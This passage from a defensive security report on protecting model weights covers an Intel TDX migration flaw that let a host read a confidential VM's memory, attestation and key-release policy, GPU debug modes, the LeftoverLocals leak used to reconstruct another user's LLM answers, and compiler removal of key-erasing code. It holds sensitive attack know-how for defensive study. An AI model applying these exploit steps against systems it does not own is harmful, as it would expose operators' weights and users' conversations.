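| AMD SEV-SNP | Private memory and processor state | Debug bit in the guest policy | The debug bit is off |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Console output | Image hashes consist only of zeros | The hash matches the approved image |

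On TDX and SEV-SNP, the image measurement does not cover the debug setting, so a VM that the operator starts in debug mode from the approved image has the same measurement as a production VM. If the key broker compares only hashes, it will release the weight key to a VM whose memory the operator can read. The broker's policy needs a separate rule for the debug bit.

Amazon's design is safer against this mistake because an all-zero value never matches the hash of a real image. It fails only if the policy does not check the hash, or if a developer enters zeros as the expected value to get a test working and leaves them there.

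### What Google and Intel reviewed

The TDX module is Intel's software that separates the hypervisor from the confidential VMs on a machine. Version 1.5 added live migration and the ability to run VMs inside a confidential VM. These features came with 34,862 additional lines of code. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) reports that Google's engineers studied this version for five months in 2025 with help from Intel's security researchers. They found five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements.

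An earlier joint review had found ten vulnerabilities in version 1.0, according to Project Zero (2023), but Intel fixed them before releasing the product. The five new ones were in the latest production release. Google's team also had better means of testing this time, because it could run the module on real hardware. It wrote tools that called the module's functions directly and used these tools to demonstrate attacks.

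### How a production VM became debuggable

Operators use live migration to repair or update a machine without shutting down the VMs on it. For an ordinary VM, the hypervisor copies the memory, which it can read. For a TDX VM, the TDX module on the first machine encrypts the memory and the module on the second decrypts it. A small helper VM on each machine checks the other machine's attestation evidence and passes on the keys. The hypervisors carry only encrypted data, and the VM is not notified of the move.

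The most serious of the five vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-30513, was in the step where the second machine imports the VM's fixed settings, including its attributes:

1. The host starts the import. The module checks that the attributes permit migration and that debug mode is off.
2. The import takes a while, so the module allows the host to interrupt it.
3. The module has not yet recorded that an import is under way, so it still accepts a call to the function that sets up a new VM. That function can turn on debug mode and then fail without undoing the change.
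4. The host resumes the import, and the module does not check the attributes again.
5. The module now treats the VM as debuggable and lets the host read the key for the migration data. With it, the host can decrypt the VM's memory.

The check in the first step was correct, but the attributes could change between the check and their use, which is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The key broker's check was also correct, since debug mode was off when the VM requested its key. An attacker would gain little by opening the VM before attestation. SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise* quotes Google's explanation that a host could wait until afterward, "ensuring secret material is present".

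Attesting again would probably not have exposed the attack. As a side effect of the attack, the altered copy had no virtual processors, so it could not run or produce attestation evidence. The original VM would still have correctly reported that its own debug mode was off. The attacker could use the decrypted data to build another VM, or cancel the migration and use any stolen passwords and disk keys against the original.

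The attack also needed only one machine, since a host could act as both source and destination. The host could start a migration, never finish it, and keep exporting the running VM's memory to watch it change. Swidowski and colleagues obtained the migration key in a single-machine demonstration.

On an inference server, the exposed memory would include any weights still in main memory, the session key that protects traffic to the GPU, and the weight key if the program had not erased it. In principle, an operator who had recorded the encrypted transfer of the weights to the GPU could then decrypt it with the session key, provided the driver had not replaced that key since the transfer.

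### Who could exploit the flaw, and the fix

The attacker had to control the hypervisor, so it could be the cloud operator, a malicious employee with enough access, or an intruder who had taken over the host. The VM also had to permit migration. Google had never enabled live migration for its production TDX VMs, so none of its customers were exposed to this flaw. Intel (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.9 out of 10 on the older version of the standard scale and 8.4 on the newer one.

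Intel fixed the flaw by adding a new internal state that begins when an import starts. In that state, the module blocks the function that sets up a new VM. The fix is in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. Intel supplied it to customers between September and December 2025, before the flaw became public.

A key broker may still accept machines without the fix. Verifiers download data from Intel listing the current versions. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, a verifier that requests the "early" data has been able to recognise the fix since February 10, 2026. The default data will not include it until February 10, 2027. The delay gives cloud companies time to test and install updates, but during that year a broker with default settings can treat a vulnerable machine as up to date. An owner with valuable weights should request the early data or require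 a minimum module version.

That minimum has already risen, because Intel (2026) disclosed three more flaws in August 2026. They affect versions up to 1.5.28 and 2.0.16, including those with the February fix. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* warn that the TDX flaws disclosed that month could let a privileged host bypass attestation checks or decrypt guest memory. Google had already updated its servers. An owner who set a minimum version in February and never raised it would accept machines with these flaws.

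Updating the module also does not prompt a guest to attest again. Swidowski and colleagues point out that TDX cannot notify a guest when the platform's software changes or when the guest moves to another machine. The broker's decision is therefore based on evidence from one point in time, and the owner has to decide how often to request new evidence.

### Why a weight key should not go to a migratable VM

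If an owner permits migration, the key-release policy needs to check the migration policy and the helper VM's program as well as the module version. Intel's architecture measures and reports both, but it does not restrict the migration policy, which the platform's owner supplies, or authenticate the helper VM's program. A careless migration policy could let a VM that has already received the key move from a patched machine to a vulnerable one.

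An inference server has little need for live migration. It can usually finish its current requests and restart on another machine, where it attests and loads the model again. This briefly interrupts service, but an operator with several servers can send requests to the others. The simplest rule is therefore to refuse the weight key to any VM whose attributes permit migration.

Swidowski and colleagues also recommend switches that apply to the whole machine. The operator would disable debuggable VMs and migration when starting the TDX module, nobody could turn them back on until the next restart, and the attestation evidence would show that they were off. A per-VM setting was not enough, because the attack changed it. With a machine-wide switch, the module could have refused to create any debuggable VM, even if a flaw let someone alter the VM's attributes. Disabling an unused feature would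 also keep attackers from reaching its code, as long as Intel blocked every route to it.

### What the other four flaws could disclose

The other four vulnerabilities do not involve debug mode. They could reveal the TDX module's own memory, which matters to guests because the module can map their private memory and migration keys into its address space while working on them.

CVE-2025-32007 let a malicious host, working with a malicious helper VM, read up to 8 KB beyond the end of the data it had supplied. The researchers' demonstration obtained a memory address inside the module, which is useful for preparing another attack but does not by itself reveal a guest's secrets.

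The remaining three flaws involved speculative execution, in which a processor runs ahead of a safety check and leaves traces in its cache of what it read. Exploiting CVE-2025-32467 and CVE-2025-27940 required a malicious host, but an attacker could exploit CVE-2025-27572 from another confidential VM on the same machine, such as a different customer's. These flaws leak very little data at a time, in one case a single bit. That is far too slow for copying weights but might be enough for a key. Intel rates the four flaws between 4.1 and 4.4 on the older scale, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers.

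Google's AI model Gemini helped find the speculative flaws. It examined 97 of the module's functions in about five hours and produced roughly 200 reports, which the researchers narrowed to 16 in three days. Intel had already fixed nine of these, and five were new. Google used Gemini 2.5 Pro for much of this work, and reports from current models would probably need less manual sorting.

The review also found a fault in the module's debug printing that a host could have used to overwrite private data with log text. Intel includes this code only in debug builds, which run only on its development systems. An owner can likewise leave diagnostic code out of an inference server's production image instead of relying on a setting to keep it off.

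### Debug and production images in Confidential Space

Google Cloud's Confidential Space uses separate images in this way. The service runs a container in a confidential VM so that several parties can combine their data without showing it to one another or to the operator. Google supplies two operating system images, and Google Cloud's *Monitor and debug workloads* explains that the debug image runs a remote login server and keeps the VM running after the program finishes. An operator can log in and open a shell inside the container, which gives much the same access as exec in Kubernetes.

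The production image has no login server. If the program fails, the operator learns only that it ended with an error code. Google recommends using the debug image until the program works as expected, and the production image for sensitive data.

A key-release policy that checks only for hardware debug mode would not distinguish a debug image from a production image, because the debug image does not need that mode. Checking the container's hash doesn't help either, since the images differ in their operating system and the same container can run on both. Google's attestation service issues a signed token with a debug-status claim, which is "disabled-since-boot" for a production image. A production image's token also has a support label such as "STABLE", which debug images lack.

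The model owner writes these requirements into the access rules for the key, and Google's identity service compares them with the token before it grants access. As with debug pods, testing the debug image with a dummy model that has its own key is safer than relaxing the rules so that the image can load the real model.

The production image blocks logins, but an operator can still redirect the program's output to Google's logging service unless the program's author has forbidden this in the container's launch policy.

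### How often debug mode stays on in production

Nobody appears to have published a count of production systems running with debug mode on, or of key brokers that would accept such a system. The TDX review examined Intel's code, not customers' deployments, so it provides neither count. Google's assurance about live migration covers only its own cloud.

Owners can check whether a past VM that allowed debugging or migration ever received a key. Google Cloud's log keeps unalterable copies of confidential VMs' attestation reports. An owner could search these for the debug bit and for permission to migrate, then compare the matches with the key broker's records. A simple test of the broker itself is to start the approved image in debug mode, request a dummy key and confirm that the broker refuses.

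### GPU profilers and developer mode

Developers of inference servers use profilers to measure how long each part of a program takes to run. NVIDIA's profilers rely partly on performance counters, hardware registers that count events on the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that someone could use these counters to infer what the GPU is doing, so NVIDIA disables them in full confidential mode. That mode also disables JTAG, an interface for debugging electronic components, and limits the server's remote management controller to basic information about the GPU card's health.

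An NVIDIA operations guide (2025) adds that confidential mode blocks developer tools such as Nsight Systems, one of the company's main profilers. The usual CUDA function for timing work on the GPU still runs but gives inaccurate results. Developers therefore have few tools left for finding out why a confidential server is slow.

NVIDIA provides a developer mode, CC-DevTools, that makes the counters available again. Encryption and bounce buffers work as in full confidential mode, so developer mode is much less dangerous than a processor's debug mode, which opens the VM's memory to the host. The counters might help someone work out a model's structure, such as the size of its layers, but they do not contain its weights. The larger risk is NVIDIA's GPU debugger, which also depends on developer mode and can read GPU memory. The debugger runs inside the guest, so an outsider would have to break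 into the guest before using it.

Intel, by contrast, classifies the TDX attribute that lets a guest use the processor's performance counters as one that does not affect security. The two positions are compatible if only the guest can read its counters, since the guest already knows what it is running.

The operator sets the GPU's mode from the host, so the model owner needs evidence of which mode it is in. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not explain how a verifier can recognise developer mode, but NVIDIA's driver reports the mode to programs in the guest. The owner can have the guest's start-up code, which is part of the measured image, check the mode and stop before requesting the weight key if the GPU is in developer mode.

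The owner should also start a GPU in developer mode and confirm that the key broker refuses to release a dummy key to it. NVIDIA's driver has a setting called the ready state, which tracks whether the system has passed attestation, and NVIDIA warns administrators not to turn it off. The ready state does not replace this test, because it cannot make up for a check the verifier never performed.

Profiling seldom requires the real weights. For many models, the running time depends on the size and arrangement of the layers and hardly at all on the values of the weights, so a developer can profile a model of the same shape with random weights. This is less reliable for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. The weights determine which parts run, so random weights may spread the work differently from the real ones.

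## LeftoverLocals: data left in GPU memory after a program ends

Data in GPU memory can outlast the program that put it there. Cloud companies rent the same GPU to one customer after another, and some servers let several users run programs on one GPU. If nothing clears the memory in between, another user's program may be able to read what is left.

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) disclosed CVE-2023-4969, a vulnerability that exposes data left in GPU memory, in GPUs from several manufacturers. A paper on the same attack, also titled *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), describes how one user could follow another's conversation with a language model, even if the two worked in separate containers. The attack recovered the model's answers but only fragments of its weights.

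### Where data can remain

| Place | What inference puts there | What can clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Registers, which hold the values a processor is working on | Numbers from the current calculation | The GPU or its driver, between programs |
| Local memory, a small, fast store inside the GPU | Small blocks of weights and inputs | The GPU or its driver, between programs |
| Global memory | All the weights, and data from users' requests | The driver, when a program releases or requests memory, or a reset of the GPU |
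| Staging buffers in the server's main memory | Weights on their way to the GPU, and users' prompts | The program, or the operating system before it reuses the memory |

LeftoverLocals affected local memory. A GPU has many compute units, each with a group of simple processors and typically 16 to 64 KB of local memory. The largest leak came from AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 compute units with 64 KB each, or about 5.5 MB in total.

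### Why one program could read another's data

Programs store values they use repeatedly in local memory because it is much faster than global memory. A model runs on the GPU as a series of short functions, such as one that multiplies two matrices. The GPU usually finishes one function before it starts the next, even if they belong to different users. On the affected GPUs, nothing erased local memory when a function ended, so the next function received memory that still held the previous function's data.

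Leftover data in local memory doesn't affect most programs, because they write to that memory before they read it. The attacker's function reads local memory before writing to it and copies whatever it finds to global memory, where the attacker can examine it. According to Trail of Bits, this takes fewer than ten lines of GPU code and no administrator rights. It leaves almost no trace, since GPUs do not log such reads.

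To check for the flaw, the researchers used one program that filled local memory with a known value and another that looked for it. They ran this test on 11 devices from seven manufacturers. They found leaks on Linux servers with several users, including between Docker containers.

The attacker has to run a program on the victim's GPU while the victim is using it, so sending prompts to a shared inference service is not enough. A customer with a GPU to themselves was not exposed. Trail of Bits thought that most large cloud companies kept their customers' GPUs separate, but could not confirm it because so little about these systems is public.

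### How the researchers rebuilt a model's answers

For the demonstration, the victim ran an open model with seven billion parameters in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models. The researchers replaced the program's routine for multiplying a matrix by a vector with a more conventional one that keeps the whole vector in local memory. They believed that the original routine would also have allowed the attack, but with more complicated mathematics. The attack had three steps:

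1. The attacker reads local memory repeatedly while the model answers several queries. Each of the model's 33 or so layers leaks about 2.5 MB of weights and 2.5 MB of inputs. Over all the layers, that is about 80 MB of weights, enough to recognise a public model and download a copy.
2. The attacker waits for the output layer, which produces the next token (a word or part of a word). This layer's input is only about 4 KB, so all of it fits in local memory. The attacker recognises it as 4 KB of numbers with zeros on either side.
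3. The attacker combines this input with the output layer's weights, about 128 MB, from the downloaded copy. The result is the token that the victim's model has just produced.

Repeating the last two steps for each token gave the attacker a readable copy of the answer. Some tokens appeared twice or not at all, depending on when the attacker's function ran. Others were wrong but close in meaning, such as the name of a different technology company.

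On the Radeon card, the researchers put the total leak at about 181 MB per query, or 33 readings of 5.5 MB.

### Why this did not recover the whole model

The researchers used a version of the model compressed to about five bits per parameter, which would take up at least 4.4 GB, so the 80 MB of leaked weights was less than 2% of the model. The attacker got the rest from a public download, which would not exist for a secret model. Without the output layer's weights, the attacker could not have reconstructed the answers this way.

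An attacker could try to collect a secret model piece by piece. At 2.5 MB per reading, the 140 GB example model would take 56,000 readings if each one contained only new weights. That is unlikely, because local memory holds only the last blocks that each compute unit processed, and these are probably much the same each time the model runs. The researchers did not try to collect a model this way.

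Even partial information about the weights can reveal which public model a company started from. *GPUBreach* (2026), which attacked the memory of a running program rather than leftover data, matched fine-tuned models to their original families using simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight.

LeftoverLocals would not normally expose the key that decrypts the weights, because the CPU usually does the decryption, in which case the key never enters the GPU's local memory.

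### How the manufacturers responded

| Manufacturer | Affected? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Optional protective mode, released from May 2024 |
| Apple | Yes | Fixes in the A17 and M3 processors; a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Yes, on some GPUs that Google tested | Driver update in December 2023 |
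| NVIDIA | No leak found | Confirmed that its devices were not affected |
| Arm | No leak found | Confirmed that its devices were not affected |
| Intel | No leak found | No statement to the researchers |

Apple had not told the researchers which older devices it had patched. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* explains that the update protects AMD cards only if an administrator turns on the new mode, which stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. AMD mentions only registers, but the mode presumably clears local memory too, since that is where the leak was.

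AMD's data-centre cards need separate updates to prevent leaks between VMs and leaks within a single VM. For the MI300X, a host driver from May 2024 covers leaks between VMs, and version 6.2.4 of ROCm, AMD's software for running calculations on its GPUs, covers leaks within one. In July 2025 AMD was still planning updates for some older consumer cards. AMD expects the mode to slow down a GPU that would otherwise run several processes at once, so an inference server with a GPU to itself should lose little speed.

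The GPU also has to finish the calculation and clear local memory as one uninterrupted step. Mesa, an open-source graphics driver, already cleared local memory on AMD cards, but it used a separate GPU function that ran after the program's own. An attacker's function could run between the two and read the data before it was cleared.

Model developers can protect themselves by making every GPU function overwrite its local memory with zeros before it ends. This is hard to do thoroughly because many of these functions are deep inside libraries. A compiler may also remove the overwriting because the program never reads the zeros.

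### Uncleared global memory

Leftover data in global memory is a greater danger to the weights. As *CloakLM* (2026) points out, an inference server keeps its weights there unchanged, in large contiguous regions, for as long as it runs. If the contents of such a region remained after the server stopped, the next program could find long stretches of intact weights.

Years before LeftoverLocals, academic researchers found that data leaked between processes through several kinds of memory on NVIDIA GPUs. Trail of Bits suggests that NVIDIA's experience with these leaks may explain why its devices were not affected in 2024.

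AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, published in February 2025, describes CVE-2024-36353, a leak from global memory. AMD's Linux drivers did not clear this memory properly, so a malicious process could read data that another process had left there. Linux 6.10 contains the fix. AMD listed its Instinct data-centre cards as unaffected and believed that products using ROCm were also safe.

A later flaw weakens that reassurance. OSV's *CVE-2026-46229* (2026), published in May, concerns the part of AMD's Linux driver that ROCm uses. The driver marked memory for wiping when a program released it but did not clear memory before giving it to another program, so newly assigned memory could still contain old data. Clearing memory at both points gives some protection if one of the wipes fails.

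No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have looked for one customer's weights on a data-centre GPU after another customer had taken it over. The same is true of GPUs split into hardware partitions with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). The attacks on MIG that *PAGE404* (2026) reviews exploit hardware that the partitions still share, such as a cache for memory addresses. They let an attacker pass signals between partitions or infer what a neighbour is doing, rather than read data left in memory. The lack of experiments is not evidence that no data remains on these GPUs.

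### Copies in main memory

Data that a GPU processes usually passes through the server's main memory and can stay there. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), researchers put unique markers into prompts for a nine-billion-parameter model that ran partly on a GPU. After one request, they found nine markers in main memory, and all were still there ten seconds later. After two more requests, they found 16.

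After the server had stopped, the researchers found no prompts in the memory regions that had belonged to it. But their method could no longer read that memory, so the result doesn't show that the operating system had overwritten it. The researchers searched only for prompts, but weights in staging buffers could persist in the same way for as long as the server keeps those buffers.

In a confidential VM, the host cannot read these copies, so leftover plaintext in staging buffers mainly helps an attacker who has already broken into the guest.

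### When NVIDIA's confidential mode clears memory

LeftoverLocals depended on two users sharing a GPU, which NVIDIA's confidential mode does not allow. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that each GPU belongs to one VM at a time. Data could still pass between programs in the same VM, or to the next customer who uses the GPU after the VM ends.

Gu and colleagues examined how an NVIDIA H100 clears memory that a guest has released:

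1. The driver in the guest divides the memory into chunks and prepares commands to overwrite each chunk with zeros.
2. The driver signs the commands, because they pass through memory that the host can change.
3. A security processor on the GPU, called SEC2, checks each signature and overwrites the chunk.
4. After the last chunk, SEC2 also flushes the GPU's caches and signals to the driver that the memory is clear.

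An H100 GPU must be reset, which wipes its memory and registers, before a new guest can set up an encrypted session with it. The reset also clears any model weights left in GPU memory by a VM that crashed before it could clean up. Until then, a hardware firewall keeps the host from reading those weights. The operator can't get around the firewall by turning off confidential mode, because that change also takes effect only after a reset.

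### Clearing and encryption on Hopper and Blackwell

Encryption can protect data for as long as it is in memory, whereas clearing removes it at one moment. As with encrypted swap, destroying the key makes any remaining data unreadable even if nobody overwrites it.

The H100, part of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, does not encrypt its global memory. NVIDIA considers this memory safe from common physical attacks because it is in the same package as the processor. The GPU's keys therefore protect data only while it is moving into or out of the GPU. Destroying the keys at a reset keeps recorded transfers unreadable but does not erase plaintext weights in global memory, so whether the next customer can read those weights depends on the wipe.

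In the newer Blackwell generation, memory encryption varies by card. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. It is less clear whether Blackwell cards with memory inside the package, such as the B200, encrypt that memory. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in GPU memory, but their experiments measured speed and did not test this. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe new encryption for the links between Blackwell GPUs, but no equivalent change to the memory. Unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise, an owner should assume that a B200 relies on clearing its memory, as the H100 does.

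Encrypted GPU memory still needs clearing between programs. The hardware decrypts data for any program that has access to the memory, so if two programs use memory under the same key, the second can read what the first left behind. Memory encryption mainly protects against someone who attaches equipment to the card.

### What independent researchers could verify

Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, could observe the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver but not the firmware on the GPU. They confirmed that the driver signs its clearing commands. They also scanned the H100's control registers from the host, making about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, and 1,042 returned a nonzero value that was not an error code. NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposed ones were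 harmless.

The study found two weaknesses in the clearing process. The host can see the clearing commands, because the driver signs but does not encrypt them, and it can change the completion signal. In principle, a false signal might make the driver reuse memory before SEC2 has cleared it. The researchers did not demonstrate this, and the memory would go to another program in the same guest, so the risk to the weights is probably small. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

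They could not verify the memory wipe at reset, which matters most when a GPU passes from one customer to the next. They based their description of the wipe on NVIDIA's patents. Because CUDA's driver is closed source, they also could not see how it protects weights on their way to the GPU, and they rated the security of that path as unknown. They tested only one H100 per VM and did not test Blackwell.

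Another independent study, CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), examined H100s in Google's cloud to see whether attestation could cover the processor and the GPU together. This is a separate question from whether the GPU clears its memory.

An owner with access to a suitable server can test whether data remains in a GPU's memory when the GPU passes from one confidential VM to the next. They would fill the memory with a known pattern from one VM, end that VM abruptly, start another on the same GPU and search newly assigned memory for the pattern. Each NVIDIA GPU has its own attestation certificate, which they could use to confirm that both VMs ran on the same one. If the pattern is gone, the reset may have removed it, or the driver may have cleared the memory just before assigning it. In either case, an ordinary program in the next customer's VM could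 not read the pattern.

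## Experiments on erasing keys from memory

A key in main memory, like data in GPU memory, stays there until something overwrites it. A program can overwrite a key after its last use, a practice called zeroization. A server can do this after decrypting its model, before it answers its first request. However, compilers often delete the line of code that overwrites the key, and the program may hold other copies that its author can't reach.

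### How a compiler deletes the erasure

This C function fetches a weight key, decrypts a model and then clears the key:

```
void load_model(void) {
    unsigned char key[32];
    fetch_key(key);
    decrypt_weights(key);
    memset(key, 0, sizeof key);
}
```

The last statement writes 32 zeros over the key. The function then returns and its variable `key` ceases to exist, so no correct program can read those zeros. An optimizing compiler removes writes that nothing reads, called dead stores, to make the program smaller and faster. This step, dead store elimination, can delete the call to `memset`. The C standard permits it because the program produces the same results either way. The key then stays on the stack until another function reuses the space.

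Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, point out that ordinary tests cannot detect when a compiler has removed the code that erases a key, since the program works just as well without it. The only reliable check they know of is to read the compiled program. The compilers GCC and Clang remove such code only when optimization is on, so the same source code may erase the key in a developer's debug build and leave it in memory in production.

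Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether removing dead stores has introduced a new leak. Their approximate method for removing dead stores never introduces a new leak, but it may keep some stores that could be removed safely.

### Techniques and projects that failed

Developers have invented many ways to stop the compiler from deleting code that erases memory. Several use `volatile`, a C keyword for values that may change in ways the compiler cannot predict. Yang and colleagues rated the techniques they found in open-source security software. They rated a technique "effective in practice" if it worked with every compiler and setting they tried but was not guaranteed to work.

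| Technique | Rating | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Special function from the operating system, on Windows, OpenBSD and FreeBSD | Effective | Missing on other systems |
| `memset_s`, an optional part of the 2011 C standard | Effective | Almost no C library included it |
| Erasure in assembly language | Effective | Each type of processor needs its own version |
| Calling `memset` through a volatile function pointer | Effective in practice | The standard does not guarantee the call |
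| Writing zeros through a volatile data pointer | Effective in practice | The standard does not guarantee the writes |
| Memory barrier, an instruction to the compiler to assume that something reads the memory | Effective in practice | Works only in GCC and Clang, and Clang may ignore its simplest form |
| Overwriting through a deliberately complicated calculation | Effective in practice | Very slow |
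| Compiler option that turns off the built-in `memset` | Flawed | Some library settings bring the built-in version back |
| Weak linkage, which hides what the erasing function does until the program is linked | Flawed | Optimization during linking reveals it |

Sources disagree about whether erasing memory through a volatile data pointer is reliable. *Erasing Sensitive Data*, a chapter in the GNU C Library manual, rejects the method because some compilers ignore `volatile` when the variable itself is not volatile. Yang and colleagues found that the method worked in GCC, Clang and Microsoft's compiler. A developer can avoid the uncertainty by using a function that is documented to erase memory.

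Yang and colleagues then examined eleven security projects in the versions current in October 2016. They modified Clang to report every erasure it deleted. Four projects (NSS, OpenVPN, Kerberos and Libsodium) used a flawed technique. Another four (Tarsnap, Libgcrypt, Crypto++ and Tor) had a sound erasing function, but their developers sometimes called plain `memset` instead. Only OpenSSL, OpenSSH and Bitcoin had a sound function and used it consistently.

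Clang deleted 51 erasures in total, 32 of them for data the researchers considered sensitive. One of these, in OpenVPN, was meant to clear a session key. Ten were in the part of the backup service Tarsnap that reads key files, where one buffer held a decrypted key. Tarsnap's developers had already fixed those ten but had not yet released the new version. Security specialists wrote all these programs, so an ordinary inference server is unlikely to do better.

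The researchers modified Clang to keep any write that looks like an erasure, meaning one that puts a fixed value over a fixed number of bytes in a variable that is about to disappear. On SPEC 2006, a standard set of test programs, speed stayed within 1% of that achieved with normal optimization. Even turning dead store elimination off entirely slowed every program by less than 2%, so speed is a weak reason to risk losing an erasure. But the modified compiler keeps only the erasures a programmer has written, and it does not erase other copies of the key.

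### Copies in registers and on the stack

A processor has to load a key into its registers to use it. When a function needs more registers than the processor has, the compiled code saves some register values on the stack and loads them back later. In *Zeroing buffers is insufficient* (2014), the developer Colin Percival explains that C offers no legal way to clear these copies, because they don't belong to any variable in the source code. When a signal interrupts a program, Linux also saves the program's registers on its stack.

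The cipher AES derives a series of round keys from the main key, and programs that use the processor's AES instructions keep these round keys in wide registers. Percival was certain that some software leaves a key in such a register long after wiping it from memory. When a program decrypts with a 128-bit key, the last round key is the main key itself. With a 256-bit key, the last round key reveals only half of the main key, but two adjacent round keys are enough to calculate all of it.

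The Tor Project bug report *Key Security* asked whether there was a reasonably portable way to fix this. It was still open when the developer yawning (2017) commented in July 2017.

Erasing a key can even create a copy of it. According to the GNU manual, a compiler may keep a short key in registers and write it to memory only because the erasing function needs an address. The function then clears the copy in memory but leaves the original in the registers. The manual still recommends erasing in most situations.

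Yang and colleagues describe a more thorough method, used in the password-hashing code of the C library musl. After hashing the real password, the code runs the same function on a test password. The second run uses the same registers and part of the stack, so it overwrites what the first left behind. A model loader could do the same by decrypting a dummy block with a dummy key as its last step. The C standard doesn't guarantee that this works, but it adds almost no overhead because it runs only once.

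### How long freed data survives

In *Shredding Your Garbage* (2005), Chow, Pfaff and colleagues measured how long data stays in memory if no one erases it. They put numbered 20-byte stamps into the memory of three machines that they and their coworkers used every day, released that memory, and then searched all of each machine's memory for the stamps once a day. At the start they found 2 to 4 MB of stamps. After 14 days, between 23 KB and 3 MB remained. The machine with the least, a Linux server, still had about 7 KB after 28 days, enough to hold more than 200 weight keys.

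Most of the surviving data was in gaps. The Linux kernel divides pages of memory into blocks of equal size, and the space left over at the end of a page can go unused for weeks. Programs leave similar gaps when they reserve a large buffer and fill only part of it. Waiting for normal activity to overwrite a key is therefore unreliable, even on a busy machine.

The researchers also traced every memory access in eight programs to compare how long data was needed with how long it lasted. In the web browser Mozilla, a piece of data was in use for 11 seconds on average. The browser released it after 21 seconds, and new data overwrote it after 40. Mozilla never overwrote 14 MB of the 94 MB it wrote and released.

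Their remedy, secure deallocation, clears memory automatically when a program releases it. Programmers don't have to know which data is secret or change their code. With it, data typically lasted 1.35 times as long as the program needed it, compared with 10 to 100 times without it. The cost depended on where the clearing took place:

| What the system cleared | When | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Heap (memory a program requests while running) | On release | Less than 7% in every test |
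| Unused stack | Every five seconds | Less than 2% |
| Unused stack | Each time a function returned | Usually 10 to 40% |
| Pages returned to the kernel | Within about five seconds | About 1% when compiling Linux |

Periodic stack clearing would suit an inference server. Chow and colleagues observed that long-running programs use a lot of stack during start-up or complicated work, then use very little while waiting for requests. Loading a model is this kind of work, so a key the loader left deep in the stack could stay there for a long time.

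Secure deallocation does not erase data that a program never releases. The terminal program xterm wrote 8 MB in the tests and released almost none of it. Secure deallocation also would not erase a weight key that a server keeps in its configuration until shutdown.

Linux has since gained a boot option, `init_on_free`, that clears memory when it goes back to the kernel. A model owner can turn it on in the guest image. It does not clear small objects that a running program releases, because the program's own memory allocator usually keeps that space for reuse.

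### Strings and garbage collectors

A C programmer chooses where the main copy of a key is stored, but in languages such as Python, Java and Go, a runtime system allocates memory and a garbage collector releases objects the program no longer uses. Chow and colleagues note that many collectors keep data in memory longer, because an unused object stays there at least until the next collection.

Strings in these languages are usually immutable, so a program can't overwrite a key stored in one with zeros. Removing a line break or converting the text to another format creates a new string and leaves the old one unchanged. Java programmers therefore often keep passwords in arrays, which they can overwrite.

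Arrays don't solve the problem completely. The usual garbage collectors in Java and .NET move objects together to free larger areas of memory. They copy each object to its new place and leave the old bytes behind until the space is reused. A program that later clears its array clears only the newest copy.

The standard version of Python does not move objects in memory, and it normally releases an object as soon as nothing refers to it. In Chow and colleagues' test, Python released data after 23 seconds on average, almost as soon as it had finished using the data. Releasing data does not clear it from memory, and the data lasted 59 seconds on average before something overwrote it.

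Libraries also make copies. The researchers followed a password through a web server to a Perl program and found it in the kernel's network buffers, three web server buffers and many Perl strings. In the text editor Emacs, they found a password stored as one string, as a set of one-character strings, and in a record of the last 100 keystrokes. Their modified kernel removed these copies, but only after the programs had ended.

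### The copies in a Python model loader

Suppose a Python program in a confidential container requests the weight key from the Confidential Data Hub over a local network connection. It receives the key as Base64 text, decodes it, stores it in a configuration object and passes it to an AES library written in C. The table follows the key through these steps.

| Copy | Can the loader's author erase it? |
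|---|---|
| Memory of the Confidential Data Hub | No, it belongs to another program |
| Kernel buffers for the local connection | No |
| Buffers and response object of the network library | Not reliably |
| Base64 text | No, the string is immutable |
| Decoded key, which the configuration refers to | No, Python's ordinary bytes type is immutable too |
| Configuration sent to other processes, such as one for each GPU | Not from the first process |
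| The AES library's copy and its round keys | Only indirectly, by releasing the library's object |
| Registers and stack | No |

On a server with eight GPUs, passing the configuration to eight worker processes could create eight more copies of the decoded key, plus copies in the data sent between processes. An error can also keep a copy in memory, because a Python exception holds references to the local variables of the functions it passed through. A program that saves a decryption error for later reporting may therefore save the key with it.

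A careful programmer can avoid some of these copies. The guest can put the raw key in a tmpfs file, and the loader can read it, unbuffered, into a `bytearray`, a Python type that programs can overwrite. This avoids the copies in the network library, the Base64 text and the immutable bytes object. If the AES library is OpenSSL, it will probably erase its copy when Python releases the object that holds it, since Yang and colleagues found no missing erasures in OpenSSL. The copies in registers and on the stack remain, and any library between Python and OpenSSL may make another.

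Decrypting in a separate tool is more reliable because the kernel frees all of the tool's memory when the tool exits. With `init_on_free`, the kernel also clears that memory, including copies nobody knew about. Only the copies in the Data Hub and the kernel's buffers still have to be dealt with separately.

An owner can test either design with a dummy key. After the model has loaded, they save the memory of every process in the guest and search it for the key as raw bytes, as Base64 and as AES round keys. A match shows that a copy of the key was not erased, but finding no match does not prove that the key is gone.

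### Current tools in C, Rust and Go

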